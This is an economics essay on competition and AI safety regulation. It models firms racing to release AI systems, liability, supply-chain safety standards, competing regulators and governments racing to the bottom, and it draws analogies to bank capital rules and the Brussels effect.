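Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, a catastrophe would cost a firm 10, and the correlation is perfect. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 0.1 in that period (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10). If tests also always detect an unsafe system, the firms would learn nothing extra from an early release, and together they would do best by waiting. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas.

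| Market share kept by the first firm | Both wait | This firm releases early, rival waits | This firm waits, rival releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.40 |

If the first firm to release keeps 70 percent of the market, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both rush, and each earns 0.40 instead of 0.45. At 60 percent, a firm is willing to wait if it expects its rival to wait, but it will rush if it expects its rival to rush. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. At 55 percent, both wait.

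Correlated risks make a rush more likely. Being first is an advantage only if both systems are safe, because otherwise there is no rival to take customers from. In this example, both are safe 90 percent of the time if the risks are perfectly correlated and 81 percent if they are independent.

Competition can also delay release too long. Real tests miss some faults, but in this model a release always shows whether a system is safe, and a rival with a very similar system learns this without releasing its own. Suppose a system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, a firm loses only 1 in a catastrophe, tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 55 percent of the market. With perfect correlation, each firm earns 0.10 if both release early and about 0.05 if both wait. But a firm that releases alone earns 0.02 while its waiting rival earns 0.18, so each firm waits for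 the other to release first.

This delay is longer than would maximize the firms' joint profits, but not necessarily longer than is best for society. Choi and colleagues show that if a catastrophe would do enough damage to society, and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society is better off when neither firm releases early. The argument for learning from early release also depends on being able to stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That may be possible with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not with a system that has already helped somebody make a virus.

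### Why liability doesn't stop the rush

If a firm had no competitors, the right level of liability could make it choose what is best for society. The firm should pay a share of the harm equal to its share of the benefits. Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm does, and a catastrophe does 20 units of harm to society. The firm receives half the benefits, so it should pay for half the harm, or 10 units.

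The table above uses a liability of 10. At that level, with two firms, every outcome is worth exactly twice as much to society as to the firms jointly, so the choice that maximizes their joint profit is also best for society. That choice is to wait, yet both firms still rush if the first one keeps 70 percent of the market. The first firm's larger share comes entirely from its rival, so it doesn't change their joint profit, but it is a large part of each firm's reason to hurry. Liability at this level makes firms account for the harm they do to the public but not for the customers they take from each other.

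Higher liability could offset this. By the same formulas, both firms in the 70 percent case would wait if a catastrophe cost a firm more than 12.6. But a court would have to know how much of the market was at stake to set the right figure, and no firm can pay more than it owns. A rule that nobody may release a system before testing it is simpler and gives each firm 0.45, so both would have a selfish reason to ask for it.

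Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This might work, but it is hard to reconcile with their assumption that firms can withdraw unsafe systems, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Which company in the chain has to comply

Many AI products come from at least two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. Laufer and colleagues show that a weak minimum safety standard can make the product less safe if it applies only to the specialist, even though regulating only the specialist may seem sensible because the risks depend on the use.

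In the simplest version of the model, the generalist first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Revenue equals the final level of safety, which has no upper limit here, and we can suppose the companies split the revenue evenly.

| Rule | Safety from the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
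|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety the generalist provides. If the generalist did nothing, the product would have a safety level of only 0.25 and would earn little, so the generalist has a reason to contribute. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the product will reach that level even if the generalist does nothing. The generalist's share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it spent on safety. The specialist provides all the safety and still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market.

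In this example, a minimum on the specialist has no effect below 0.375, lowers safety between 0.375 and 0.5, and raises it above 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will lower safety in this way however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. In their own example, where the companies renegotiate the split after the rule is announced, safety drops only from 0.50 to 0.49.

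When the rule covers both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each was willing to do extra safety work if the other did too, but neither could trust the other's promise until the rule made it binding.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a later model, in which one company provides an AI model to several competing firms and the firms bear the cost of accidents. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. Setting a minimum for the firms' safety investment does not backfire in this setting. The minimum has no effect if it is below the level the firms would choose anyway, and a higher one never reduces investment by the provider or the firms.

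The difference comes from how the downstream firm responds when the provider does less. In Tsoy's model, each extra batch of training data costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last. The firm buys data until another batch isn't worth the price, so it stops at the same total however much the provider has contributed. If that total is 100 units and the provider's contribution falls from 40 to 10, the firm's own contribution rises from 60 to 90. A minimum of 80 gives the provider no new opportunity to do less, because the firm was already making up any shortfall. The specialist in the other model doesn't do this without a rule, because each further improvement costs it more than the last.

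Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler costs and its less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs probably matter most, because competition affects how much safety is worth to Tsoy's firms but doesn't cause them to replace the provider's missing work.

Which model fits better should depend on the fault. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give bad legal advice, even if the provider neglected the problem. The agency would have much more trouble finding and removing a dangerous ability hidden in the underlying AI model. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, for which regulating only the downstream company seems unwise.

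Competition between the downstream firms usually increases safety in Tsoy's model, even beyond the level that would maximize the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't reward it for all the benefits of its safety work. A minimum safety standard for the provider can correct this, although a very strict one could drive it out of the market.

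### Competing regulators inside one state

A state can also keep one set of safety targets but let several private regulators compete to enforce them. This arrangement, called a regulatory market, lies between a common rulebook and competition among governments. The government licenses the regulators, and every AI company has to use one. Supporters hope that competition will lead regulators to invent better ways of detecting unsafe behavior.

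Whether regulators catch careless developers depends on how the government pays them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds good and bad regulators to the race in Han and colleagues' model. A good regulator catches 60 percent of careless developers and costs 1 unit more to run than a bad one, which catches none. Developers can see which kind they have before deciding how careful to be.

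Suppose the government pays a regulator 1.2 for each careless developer it catches. If developers are careful whenever they face a good regulator, that regulator catches nobody, so it earns no reward and loses 1, while a bad regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and developers go back to being careless.

The alternative is to pay every regulator 1.2 but take the money back if it misses a breach. A good regulator whose developers are careful makes 0.2, while a bad one whose developers are careless makes nothing. This makes investing in detection profitable, and many, but not all, regulators in the simulations do so.

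Alalawi and colleagues, by contrast, find that rewards for catching unsafe developers can do some good if AI isn't too risky for users. In their model, developers choose how to behave without knowing how good the regulator is, so they can't adapt to avoid being caught. In practice, large AI companies would probably learn quickly how thorough their regulator was, which is a reason to prefer the payment scheme that Bova and colleagues recommend.

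That scheme requires the government to discover breaches its regulators missed. A bad accident might reveal one, but only after the harm was done. To find breaches earlier, the government would need much of the expertise it was hoping to buy.

The model also assigns developers to regulators, whereas the original proposal lets developers choose. A developer with a choice would be tempted to pick the regulator least likely to catch violations, and regulators that needed customers would be tempted to enforce the rules less strictly. The government could revoke a lax regulator's license, but when the competing regulators are themselves governments, usually no higher authority can do the same.

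## What changes when rival governments set the standards

A single government can stop the developers it regulates from undercutting each other on safety, but when each developer answers to a different government, the governments may undercut each other instead. A small model made up for this comparison can show how much this reduces safety and why. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, so its safety levels aren't forecasts.

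### Two blocs with one developer each

Two regimes, or blocs, each have one developer, and the developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as control of a new market. Each developer has a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning is 1/2 + 0.2 × (rival's s − own s). Equally safe developers each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a developer whose safety level is 0.5 below its rival's has a 60 percent chance.

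A safety level of s costs a developer 10s. Its system causes expected harm of 100(1 − s)²/2, which is 50 with no precautions (s = 0) and 0 with complete safety (s = 1). Half of this harm falls on the other bloc. The developer bears 40% of the total, for instance through lawsuits and lost customers, all of it from the half that falls at home.

A bloc's payoff is its expected prize, minus what its developer spends on safety and the harm both blocs' AI systems do to its own people. There is no enmity between blocs, so a bloc that loses the race misses the prize but doesn't otherwise mind its rival's victory. Developers can't move between blocs, and each follows its home bloc's rules wherever it sells.

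A developer that raises its safety level by 0.01 loses 0.1 directly and another 0.2 because its chance of winning falls by 0.2 percentage points. In return, it prevents harm of about 1 − s.

With no rules, a developer counts only 0.4 of that harm, so it adds safety until 0.4(1 − s) falls to the cost of 0.3, at s = 0.25. A government that sets a minimum for its own developer faces the same cost but counts all the harm at home, so it stops when 0.5(1 − s) = 0.3, at s = 0.4. An authority that writes a common rulebook to maximise joint welfare counts all the harm in both blocs. It also ignores the 0.2 of the cost that comes from losing some of the prize, because whatever one bloc loses, the other gains. That leaves a cost of 0.1, so it stops when 1 − s = 0.1, at s = 0.9.

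| Who decides | Cost of 0.01 more safety | Share of harm counted | Safety level | Payoff to each bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, with no rules | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 19.4 |
| Competing governments | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 28 |
| A common authority | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 40.5 |

For example, when both developers are at 0.4, each bloc expects 50 from the prize, spends 4 on safety and suffers harm of 18, which leaves 28.

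Competing governments are better than none here only because each counts some harm that its developer ignores. If 60 percent of the harm fell abroad, a government would count only the other 40 percent, which is no more than its developer counts, and its minimum standard would have no effect.

### The governments' dilemma

Each government would like both blocs to require 0.9, but neither has a reason to do so alone.

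| | Bloc B requires 0.9 | Bloc B requires 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A requires 0.9** | A gets 40.5, B gets 40.5 | A gets 21.75, B gets 46.75 |
| **Bloc A requires 0.4** | A gets 46.75, B gets 21.75 | A gets 28, B gets 28 |

If A drops from 0.9 to 0.4 while B stays at 0.9, A gains 10 of the expected prize and saves 5 on safety, but its own people suffer 8.75 more harm, for a net gain of 6.25. B loses 10 of the expected prize and also suffers 8.75 more harm, for a total loss of 18.75. A gains the same 6.25 by dropping if B has already dropped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each government ends up with 28 instead of the 40.5 it would have had if both had stayed at 0.9.

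Both governments could sincerely sign a declaration in favour of 0.9 and then enact 0.4. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes something similar in AI diplomacy, where every major player endorses "responsible AI" but delays or weakens the constraints. It calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and asks whether governments that give up regulation to win a race become more secure.

A common rulebook can deliver most of the possible benefit with a standard well below 0.9, because the early precautions prevent the most harm. At a shared minimum of 0.65, halfway between 0.4 and 0.9, each bloc gets 37.4 and achieves three-quarters of the possible gain.

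Governments might also keep to 0.9 without a common authority if they could watch and respond to each other over time, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose each bloc requires 0.9 until the other lowers its standard, and then requires 0.4 forever. A bloc that lowers its standard first gains 6.25 once and loses 12.5 in every later round. Keeping 0.9 is therefore worthwhile if a bloc values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. As with firms, the threat fails if a bloc can hide what its developer is doing or if the prize is a lasting lead that can be won only once.

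### Taking the prize and ignoring harm abroad

A government in the model has two reasons to require too little safety. A lower standard helps its developer take the prize from the rival, and half of the harm falls on people the government doesn't answer to. The table shows the safety level that competing governments choose when the model includes both reasons, one or neither. In the top row, safety has no effect on who wins.

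| | All harm stays at home | Half the harm falls abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety doesn't affect who wins** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Less safety helps a developer win** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The two reasons multiply each other's effects. With neither, safety falls short of 1 by 0.1. The contest for the prize triples this gap to 0.3, and ignoring harm abroad then doubles it to 0.6. Ignoring harm abroad alone leaves each bloc 0.5 worse off than in the best outcome. The contest alone leaves each bloc 2 worse off, and both together leave it 12.5 worse off.

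A treaty could recover most of the loss without a shared safety standard. If it made each bloc pay for all the harm its developer did abroad, competing governments would choose 0.7 and each would get 38.5, recovering 10.5 of the lost 12.5. Somebody would still have to trace the harm and make the blocs pay.

*Regulatory Competition in Focus* (Esty, 2000) reports a strong consensus that harm across borders calls for common rules, and finds the argument for letting rules differ much stronger when harm doesn't cross borders. The model supports the first point but gives a reason for caution about the second, because blocs can race to the bottom even when all harm stays at home. In that case, a bloc that lowers its standard from 0.9 to 0.7 while its rival stays at 0.9 raises its payoff from 40.5 to 42.5. The rival then lowers its standard too, and each gets 38.5. Harm abroad makes the losses from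 the race much larger.

Whether the harm goes both ways affects who will agree to a common rulebook. Oates points out that two places that pollute each other can both gain by cutting back, but a place upstream has little reason to help one downstream unless it is compensated. Suppose half the harm from A's developer still falls on B, but all the harm from B's developer stays in B. Competing governments then choose 0.4 in A and 0.7 in B, which gives A 43 and B 23.5. If both moved to 0.9, B would get 40.25 but A only 40.75. A would refuse unless B paid it at least 2.25, which is much less than the 16.75 B would gain from the move.

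Kennedy (1994), in *Equilibrium Pollution Taxes in Open Economies with Imperfect Competition*, separates similar motives for setting pollution taxes. The paper distinguishes a "rent capture effect", in which countries lower taxes to win profits from foreigners, from a "pollution-shifting effect", in which they raise taxes to send dirty production elsewhere. The two-bloc model has nothing like the second effect, because developers do not relocate. A government might well prefer a risky laboratory to be in another country, but this would protect its people only from harm that stays near the laboratory.

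If the prize doubles to 200, competing governments require no safety at all, because every 0.01 of safety now lowers a government's expected winnings by 0.5 and prevents at most 0.5 of the harm it counts. The common authority still chooses 0.9, since somebody wins the prize in any case. So the more valuable governments expect AI to be, the more they gain from a common rulebook and the more tempted they are to break it.

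### Several developers in each bloc

Governments require more safety when each bloc has two developers. Suppose each developer's chance of winning is now 1/4 + 0.2 × (average safety of its three rivals − own safety), with costs and harm as before. A developer that cuts safety takes business equally from all three rivals, but one of them is in its own bloc, and its government gains nothing when business moves between its own firms.

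When a government raises safety by 0.01 at each of its developers, each therefore loses only two-thirds as much of the prize as a developer raising safety alone would. The cost per developer is 0.1 + 0.133, so the government stops raising safety when 0.5(1 − s) = 0.233, at about 0.53. Developers with no rules would still choose 0.25, and a common authority would still choose 0.9. *Pollution, Pigouvian Taxes, and Asymmetric International Oligopoly* derives emission taxes that also include separate corrections for coordinating a country's own firms, taking profits from foreigners, and pollution that crosses borders.

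Total harm rises in this example even though each developer meets a higher standard. Four developers at a standard of 0.53 cause total harm of about 44, compared with 36 from two developers at 0.4. This follows from assuming that each new developer brings its own full share of danger. The example still shows that a bloc whose leading firms mostly compete with each other has less reason to keep its standards low than a bloc with a single national champion.

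### Whether a captured authority would do worse

In the model, the common authority acts in everyone's interest, which is a generous assumption. Industry often gains enough influence over a regulator that it serves the industry instead of the public, a problem known as regulatory capture. Opponents of a common rulebook can reasonably argue that companies could capture one authority more easily than several.

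Suppose a captured authority counts only a fraction f of the harm. It adds safety until f(1 − s) = 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it counts half the harm and 0.6 if it counts a quarter. It chooses less safety than competing governments, which choose 0.4, only if it ignores more than five-sixths of the harm.

The threshold is so low because even a badly captured common authority has no reason to help one bloc's developer beat the other's. If all harm stays within the bloc that causes it, the common authority does worse than rival governments when it counts less than a third of the harm. With two developers in each bloc, it does worse when it counts less than about a fifth.

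The threshold is also one-sixth for national governments that are free from capture. If each counted only 80 percent of the harm to its own people, it would require 0.25, which its developer would choose anyway. A common authority that also counted 80 percent would require 0.875. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* why competing governments may be easy to capture. A company needs only one willing government. It can move operations to a country with light rules and share some of its gains there, for instance through well-paid jobs, which gives that country a reason to loosen its rules further. Their example is Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies while other EU members bore some of the cost.

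A captured common authority makes competing governments worse off only if its rules prevent them from setting stricter ones. If it sets only a minimum, each government can require more, and in this model each would still choose 0.4.

An authority could also be too strict. A rule requiring complete safety would give each bloc 40, still far more than the 28 each gets when governments compete. But if all harm stayed within the bloc that caused it and safety cost three times as much, each bloc would get 22.5 under competition and only 20 under complete safety. An over-strict common rule is most harmful when precautions are expensive and people in other blocs don't need them.

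### What the model leaves out

In the model, only the prize moves between blocs. If developers could move too, a government would have more to lose from a strict rule, including jobs and tax revenue.

The model also assumes that everyone already knows how much harm each precaution prevents. In practice, trying different rules can help governments find out. Oates gives the example of emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute. American states tried several versions in the 1970s and 1980s, and Oates doubts that the national market for sulfur permits would have followed in 1990 without them. A common AI rulebook adopted too early could prevent this kind of learning. However, a bloc that tries out lax rules for a very dangerous system also puts its neighbours at risk.

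Both blocs are assumed to want the same balance between safety and cost, so a single standard suits them equally well. Real populations want different balances, which is the starting point of Tiebout sorting, and a uniform rule can then be expensive. Oates describes a study of one set of contaminants in American drinking water, in which the national standard cost households on the smallest water systems a net $650 or more a year. Only households on the largest systems gained, because treatment costs far less per household when many share it.

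Bank regulators face a similar choice. In the model in *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), regulators that act separately set lower standards than a central one would, and the gain from a central regulator grows as the countries' financial systems become more connected. Countries lose less by giving up their independence when they are alike. By the same reasoning, a common standard suits AI safety rules about disasters that every government fears better than rules about, say, what a chatbot may discuss.

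### When competition between governments works

Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* gives the best-known argument that governments competing for industry can choose the right standards. The model's result depends on what a jurisdiction gains when capital arrives.

In the model of competing towns, capital earns the same after-tax return everywhere, so the last factory to arrive is paid about as much as it adds to output. A town loses almost nothing if that factory leaves, so it has no reason to accept more pollution than the extra output is worth to its residents. In the two-bloc model, the prize is worth far more than what a bloc gives up to win it, and every point one bloc gains comes from the other.

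The result needs several premises to hold together, and AI strains nearly all of them.

Oates and Schwab's result assumes that jurisdictions are small and ignore each other's choices, unlike the few governments that host leading AI developers. Size alone may not invalidate the result. *Environmental Standards in a Large Open Economy* finds that it still holds in a large economy if the government has a separate tax on capital and uses it optimally, though that tax can no longer be zero.

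Governments must also have enough tools. A government that can tax or subsidise capital directly doesn't have to use its pollution limit for that purpose. The two-bloc model exaggerates the temptation to lower the safety standard because the standard is the only tool governments have in it. A real government that wanted its developer to win could offer money or cheap electricity instead. Rival subsidies might be wasteful, but they wouldn't require anyone to weaken safety rules.

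The harm must all stay at home, which is unlikely for AI systems that people use all over the world.

Finally, officials must know what their residents want and act on it. Swire says this requires knowing four things: how much industry a looser rule will attract, how far that will raise wages, how much damage it will do, and how residents weigh the wages against the damage. An AI regulator would struggle to estimate any of these. Its mistakes could make rules too strict or too lax, so they are a reason to doubt that competition is efficient, but not evidence of a race to the bottom. Voters within a jurisdiction must also be alike, because Oates and Schwab find that majority rule can otherwise distort both taxes and environmental standards.

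When these premises fail, competition may still do little damage. Oates stresses that how large the loss is matters more than whether there is one, and cites an estimate that competition over taxes on capital typically costs regional governments less than 3 percent of revenue. In the two-bloc model, each bloc loses nearly a third of its best payoff, but that figure comes from invented numbers.

### Whether market failure returns between governments

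Sinn (2002), in *The New Systems Competition*, argues that economists shouldn't expect competition between governments to work. His "Selection Principle" starts from the premise that governments take on the tasks that private markets do badly. He adds that people and capital can now cross borders easily, so governments compete for them much as firms compete for customers. Sinn concludes that whatever made the market fail is likely to make competition between governments fail too. He applies this argument to welfare, infrastructure and banking.

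Sinn's banking example comes closest to AI safety. People who lend to a bank can't easily tell how much risk it takes, and the bank can't lose more than its own capital, so it has a reason to gamble. Lenders expect this and demand higher interest, which leaves the banks worse off. A strict regulator solves the problem for everyone. But if some lenders are foreign, a regulator can help its banks at the foreign lenders' expense by quietly loosening the rules, and it gains more when the foreign share is larger. Governments in the two-bloc model have the same incentive because half the harm falls abroad.

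The first premise is too generous to governments, which also regulate to please powerful industries. Even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't always follow. Pollution is a market failure because a factory owner ignores the harm to the neighbours' lungs. In Oates and Schwab's model, local governments correct that failure, and competition between them doesn't bring it back, because everybody who breathes the smoke votes in the same town. The harm in Sinn's own infrastructure example is also smaller than the principle suggests. Competing countries still have a reason to build the right roads and ports, but the people who can't move pay for those that mobile companies use.

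The failure returns when it involves people on both sides of a border. Under a common rulebook, a single authority counts both the harm that each developer ignores and the prize that each takes from the other. If the developers belong to different blocs, each government counts only its own developer's gains and losses and the harm to some of the victims. Sinn is therefore probably right about races for a valuable AI prize, but because these races cross borders, not because of a general principle about states and markets.

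Sinn also argues that competition can lead governments to copy the wrong policies, contrary to the common defence that it forces badly run governments to copy successful ones. A company run by nature lovers may survive in a protected market, but in a competitive one cheaper polluters will drive it out. Governments can make a similar mistake when they judge success by what is good for their own country. If one bloc in the model requires 0.9 and the other 0.4, the careful bloc has 21.75 and the lax one 46.75. A government looking for a policy to copy would choose the lax one, and once both blocs had adopted it, each would have 28.

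Even so, Sinn accepts that the failure of competition doesn't by itself justify a central authority, which might do worse. In the two-bloc model, a central authority would have to be very bad to do worse than the competing governments, but the model also assumes that each developer answers only to its own government.

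## Whether the rule follows the developer's home or the customer's market

The two-bloc model uses a home-country rule, under which each developer follows its home bloc's standard wherever it sells. A government that lowers its standard therefore gives its own developer an advantage in every market. Under a host-country rule, every seller must meet the standard of the market it sells in, wherever it is based. If a government lowers its standard, foreign sellers in its market benefit too, so its own firms gain no advantage over them.

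Emission limits for new cars follow the customer's market. The ICCT (2017), a research group that studies vehicle emissions, points out that such a limit costs every producer the same, so a carmaker gains nothing by moving its factory out of the country. But a carmaker could escape a limit on its factory's smoke by moving the factory, and still sell to the same customers.

### Bank regulators under home-country rules

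Economists have studied both kinds of rule for banks. A bank lends deposits together with its shareholders' money, called equity capital, which absorbs losses first. Regulators require banks to fund a minimum share of their lending with equity. A higher requirement makes a bank less likely to fail but raises its costs.

*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models competing regulators under a home-country rule, which helps to explain why the standards in the model come out too low. Each of two countries has one bank, and both banks lend in both countries. Each regulator cares about financial stability at home and its own bank's profits. If a regulator lowers its requirement, its bank's costs fall and the bank takes customers from its foreign rival in both markets.

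The regulator also ignores a benefit that a stricter requirement would have abroad. Bahaj and Malherbe (2023) explain in *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* that a stricter requirement weakens competition, so all banks earn more on their loans. They then have more reason to monitor borrowers, which makes foreign banks safer. These two motives closely match those in the two-bloc model, where governments try to take the prize and ignore harm abroad.

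A regulatory union with a single standard would remove both motives, but countries with different needs would lose the freedom to set different rules. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that all the countries will prefer a union only if its standard is higher than the strictest country's existing one, so a compromise between the national standards would not win them all over.

In the two-bloc model, if safety costs half as much in B as in A, competing governments choose 0.4 in A and 0.5 in B.

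| | Bloc A's payoff | Bloc B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires 0.4, B requires 0.5** | 32.75 | 30.25 |
| **Both require 0.45** | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| **Both require 0.6** | 36 | 39 |

The laxer bloc, A, rejects the compromise standard of 0.45 because it would have to tighten its standard while B loosened. It accepts 0.6 because B would also become more careful.

Regulatory unions that include only some countries are harder to form, for two reasons given by Dell'Ariccia (2015) in *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union*. The members' banks still compete with outside banks, so a stricter common standard would lose them business. And once the members tighten their rules, outsiders have less to gain by joining. Two AI blocs that agreed on a strict home-country standard could face the same problems with a third bloc.

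A union may also depend on national inspectors who would rather not find problems. Dell'Ariccia gives an example in which a bank chooses among three projects with expected returns of 1.8, 1.55 and 1.275 per unit invested. The riskier projects return less on average, but a bank with little equity prefers them because it doesn't bear the full loss if they fail. Suppose a national supervisor loses the equivalent of 0.4 in reputation when it intervenes. It will move a bank from the riskiest project to the safest, because the gain of 0.525 exceeds that loss, but it won't move a bank from the middle project, where the gain is only 0.25. A central authority that loses no reputation by intervening would act in both cases.

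If a central authority makes the decisions about banks but a national supervisor inspects them, the supervisor may avoid looking closely. When the two disagree enough, banks can take more risk than if either had done both jobs. An international AI authority that relied on national inspectors could have the same problem.

### Host-country rules in the two-bloc model

We can model a host-country rule by dividing the prize of 100 into two markets worth 50 each, one in each bloc. Both developers sell in both markets, and each bloc sets the standard for its own market. All sellers in a market face the same safety costs, so they pass those costs on to customers there. Half the harm from systems sold in one bloc still falls on the other.

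A government's standard no longer affects which developer wins, so the government counts only the direct cost of 0.1 for each extra 0.01 of safety. As in the earlier version where safety didn't affect who won, it sets the standard at 0.8, or at 0.9 if all the harm stays in the market where the system is sold.

| Who sets the standard, and for whom | Safety level | Payoff to each bloc |
|---|---|---|
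| Each bloc, for its own developer | 0.4 | 28 |
| Each bloc, for its own market | 0.8 | 40 |
| Each bloc, for its own market, with no harm outside it | 0.9 | 40.5 |
| A common authority, for everyone | 0.9 | 40.5 |

Under host-country standards, a country no longer gains by undercutting. If A lowered its standard from 0.8 to 0.4, its customers would save 4, but its people would suffer 8 more harm and its developer would win no more often. The size of the prize also stops affecting the standards. Doubling it to 200 reduced home-country standards to zero but leaves host-country standards at 0.8.

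In this model, host-country rules achieve nearly everything a common rulebook would, without governments having to agree on a standard. The standard reaches only 0.8 because host-country rules do nothing about harm that arrives from systems sold elsewhere.

Rules that follow the customer's market can also make standards too strict. If developers can't pass their safety costs on to customers, half the cost of A's standard falls on B's developer, and A ignores that half. With no harm outside the market, A then stops raising its standard when 1 − s = 0.05, at s = 0.95. The loss is small here, with each bloc getting about 40.4 instead of 40.5.

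### Competing for capital instead of customers

Bank regulators under host-country rules can overshoot for a different reason. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, includes an extra requirement that each country can raise in good times and cut in bad ones. It covers all loans made in the country, including those by foreign banks, although other countries' regulators only have to enforce it up to 2.5 percent. Bahaj and Malherbe find that covering foreign banks too removes regulators' motive to win market share for domestic banks. But equity is scarce, and banks can move it to whichever country offers the best return. Each country wants more of it because it makes bank failures less damaging.

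A stricter requirement can attract equity or drive it away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's banks have 10 in equity. A requirement of 10 percent lets them lend 100, and at a profit margin of 2 percent they earn 2. If the requirement rises to 12.5 percent, they can lend only 80, but scarcer loans raise the margin to 3 percent. They earn 2.4 on the same equity, so more equity flows in from abroad. At 25 percent, they lend 40 at a margin of 5 percent and earn only 2, so some equity leaves again.

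When a higher requirement attracts equity, each country sets its requirement too high because it ignores its neighbour's loss. The countries instead undercut each other to attract equity when a higher requirement drives it away.

Bahaj and Malherbe work out the boundary between these cases for a simple version in which the total supply of equity is fixed. Let q be the probability that a country's loans succeed, λ the extra damage to society for each unit that failed banks can't repay, and α a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when borrowers respond more to interest rates. Countries have a reason to undercut each other if λ is above (q − α)/((1 − q)α), and to overshoot if it is below. With α at 0.75 and q at 0.9, the boundary is 2. If q falls to 0.8, the boundary drops to 0.33, so much less damage is enough to give countries a reason to undercut each other.

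Their model therefore predicts that countries will raise the requirement too far in normal times and cut it too far in a crisis. The incentive is strongest for small countries, which can draw equity from many others.

The nearest equivalent to bank equity in AI may be computing power, which a developer can use to serve customers wherever they pay most. The analogy is loose because extra computing power doesn't make a country's AI systems safer the way extra equity makes its banks safer. Another of Bahaj and Malherbe's ideas, which they call speculative, applies more directly. A regulator might set a strict requirement for loans made in its country but looser rules that follow its own banks abroad. Similarly, a government could be strict about the AI products that anyone sells to its citizens but lax about how its own developers train their models.

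### A race to the top under home-country rules

A home-country rule doesn't always lead to low standards. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, tried to explain why countries such as Switzerland had set capital requirements above the Basel III level. In their model, banks follow home-country rules and differ in how well they monitor borrowers. Borrowing firms can't tell good banks from bad ones, but they know that a stricter requirement drives out the weakest banks, so they will pay more for a loan from a bank in a strictly regulated country.

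In equilibrium, a country that tightens its requirement reduces its banks' total lending. Foreign banks benefit because they gain business. Foreign consumers lose because firms borrow less and produce less for the market that both countries share. Foreign taxpayers also lose because the extra business draws weaker banks into their market, and taxpayers insure those banks' deposits.

The result depends on how much weight governments give to bank profits, consumers and taxpayers. If they weigh all three equally, a stricter rule does the neighbouring country more harm than good. Each country ignores that harm and sets its standard too high, which Haufler and Maier call a race to the top. If governments cared only about bank profits, a stricter rule would simply help the neighbour, and countries would set their standards too low, as in Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model.

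Equal weights alone wouldn't produce a race to the top in AI safety. The governments in the two-bloc model already give harm to their people the same weight as their developer's winnings, and they still choose 0.4. The difference is that strictness in Haufler and Maier's model pushes risk onto the neighbour, whereas a stricter standard in one AI bloc makes the other safer. An AI rule might push risk abroad if it sent customers to careless foreign developers, but mostly if the resulting harm stayed in those developers' own countries.

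### How one market's rule can spread

Host-country rules may also raise safety outside the market that adopts them. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995. California has a large car market, and carmakers must meet its strict emission rules to sell there. Making one kind of car is cheaper than making two, so they may build all their cars to California's standard. Other governments then have less reason to keep laxer rules for the sake of those companies.

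Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, extends the argument to the European Union and calls it the Brussels effect. In the first stage, international companies apply EU rules to their business elsewhere, even though no other government requires it. In the second, companies that already bear the cost may lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors. The first stage can happen without the second, so a researcher who compares only countries' laws could miss the first.

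The California effect needs a large market and savings from making one product for everyone. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions for the Brussels effect:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its government has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital.
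- Companies find it impractical, or not worth the cost, to follow different rules in different markets.

The last condition can hold for several reasons. A merger between global companies can't go ahead in only some countries, so the strictest competition authority decides for everyone. A company may be unable to separate its services for technical reasons, as sometimes happens with data privacy, or it may save money by making one version. It may also want to avoid telling some customers that it protects them less than others.

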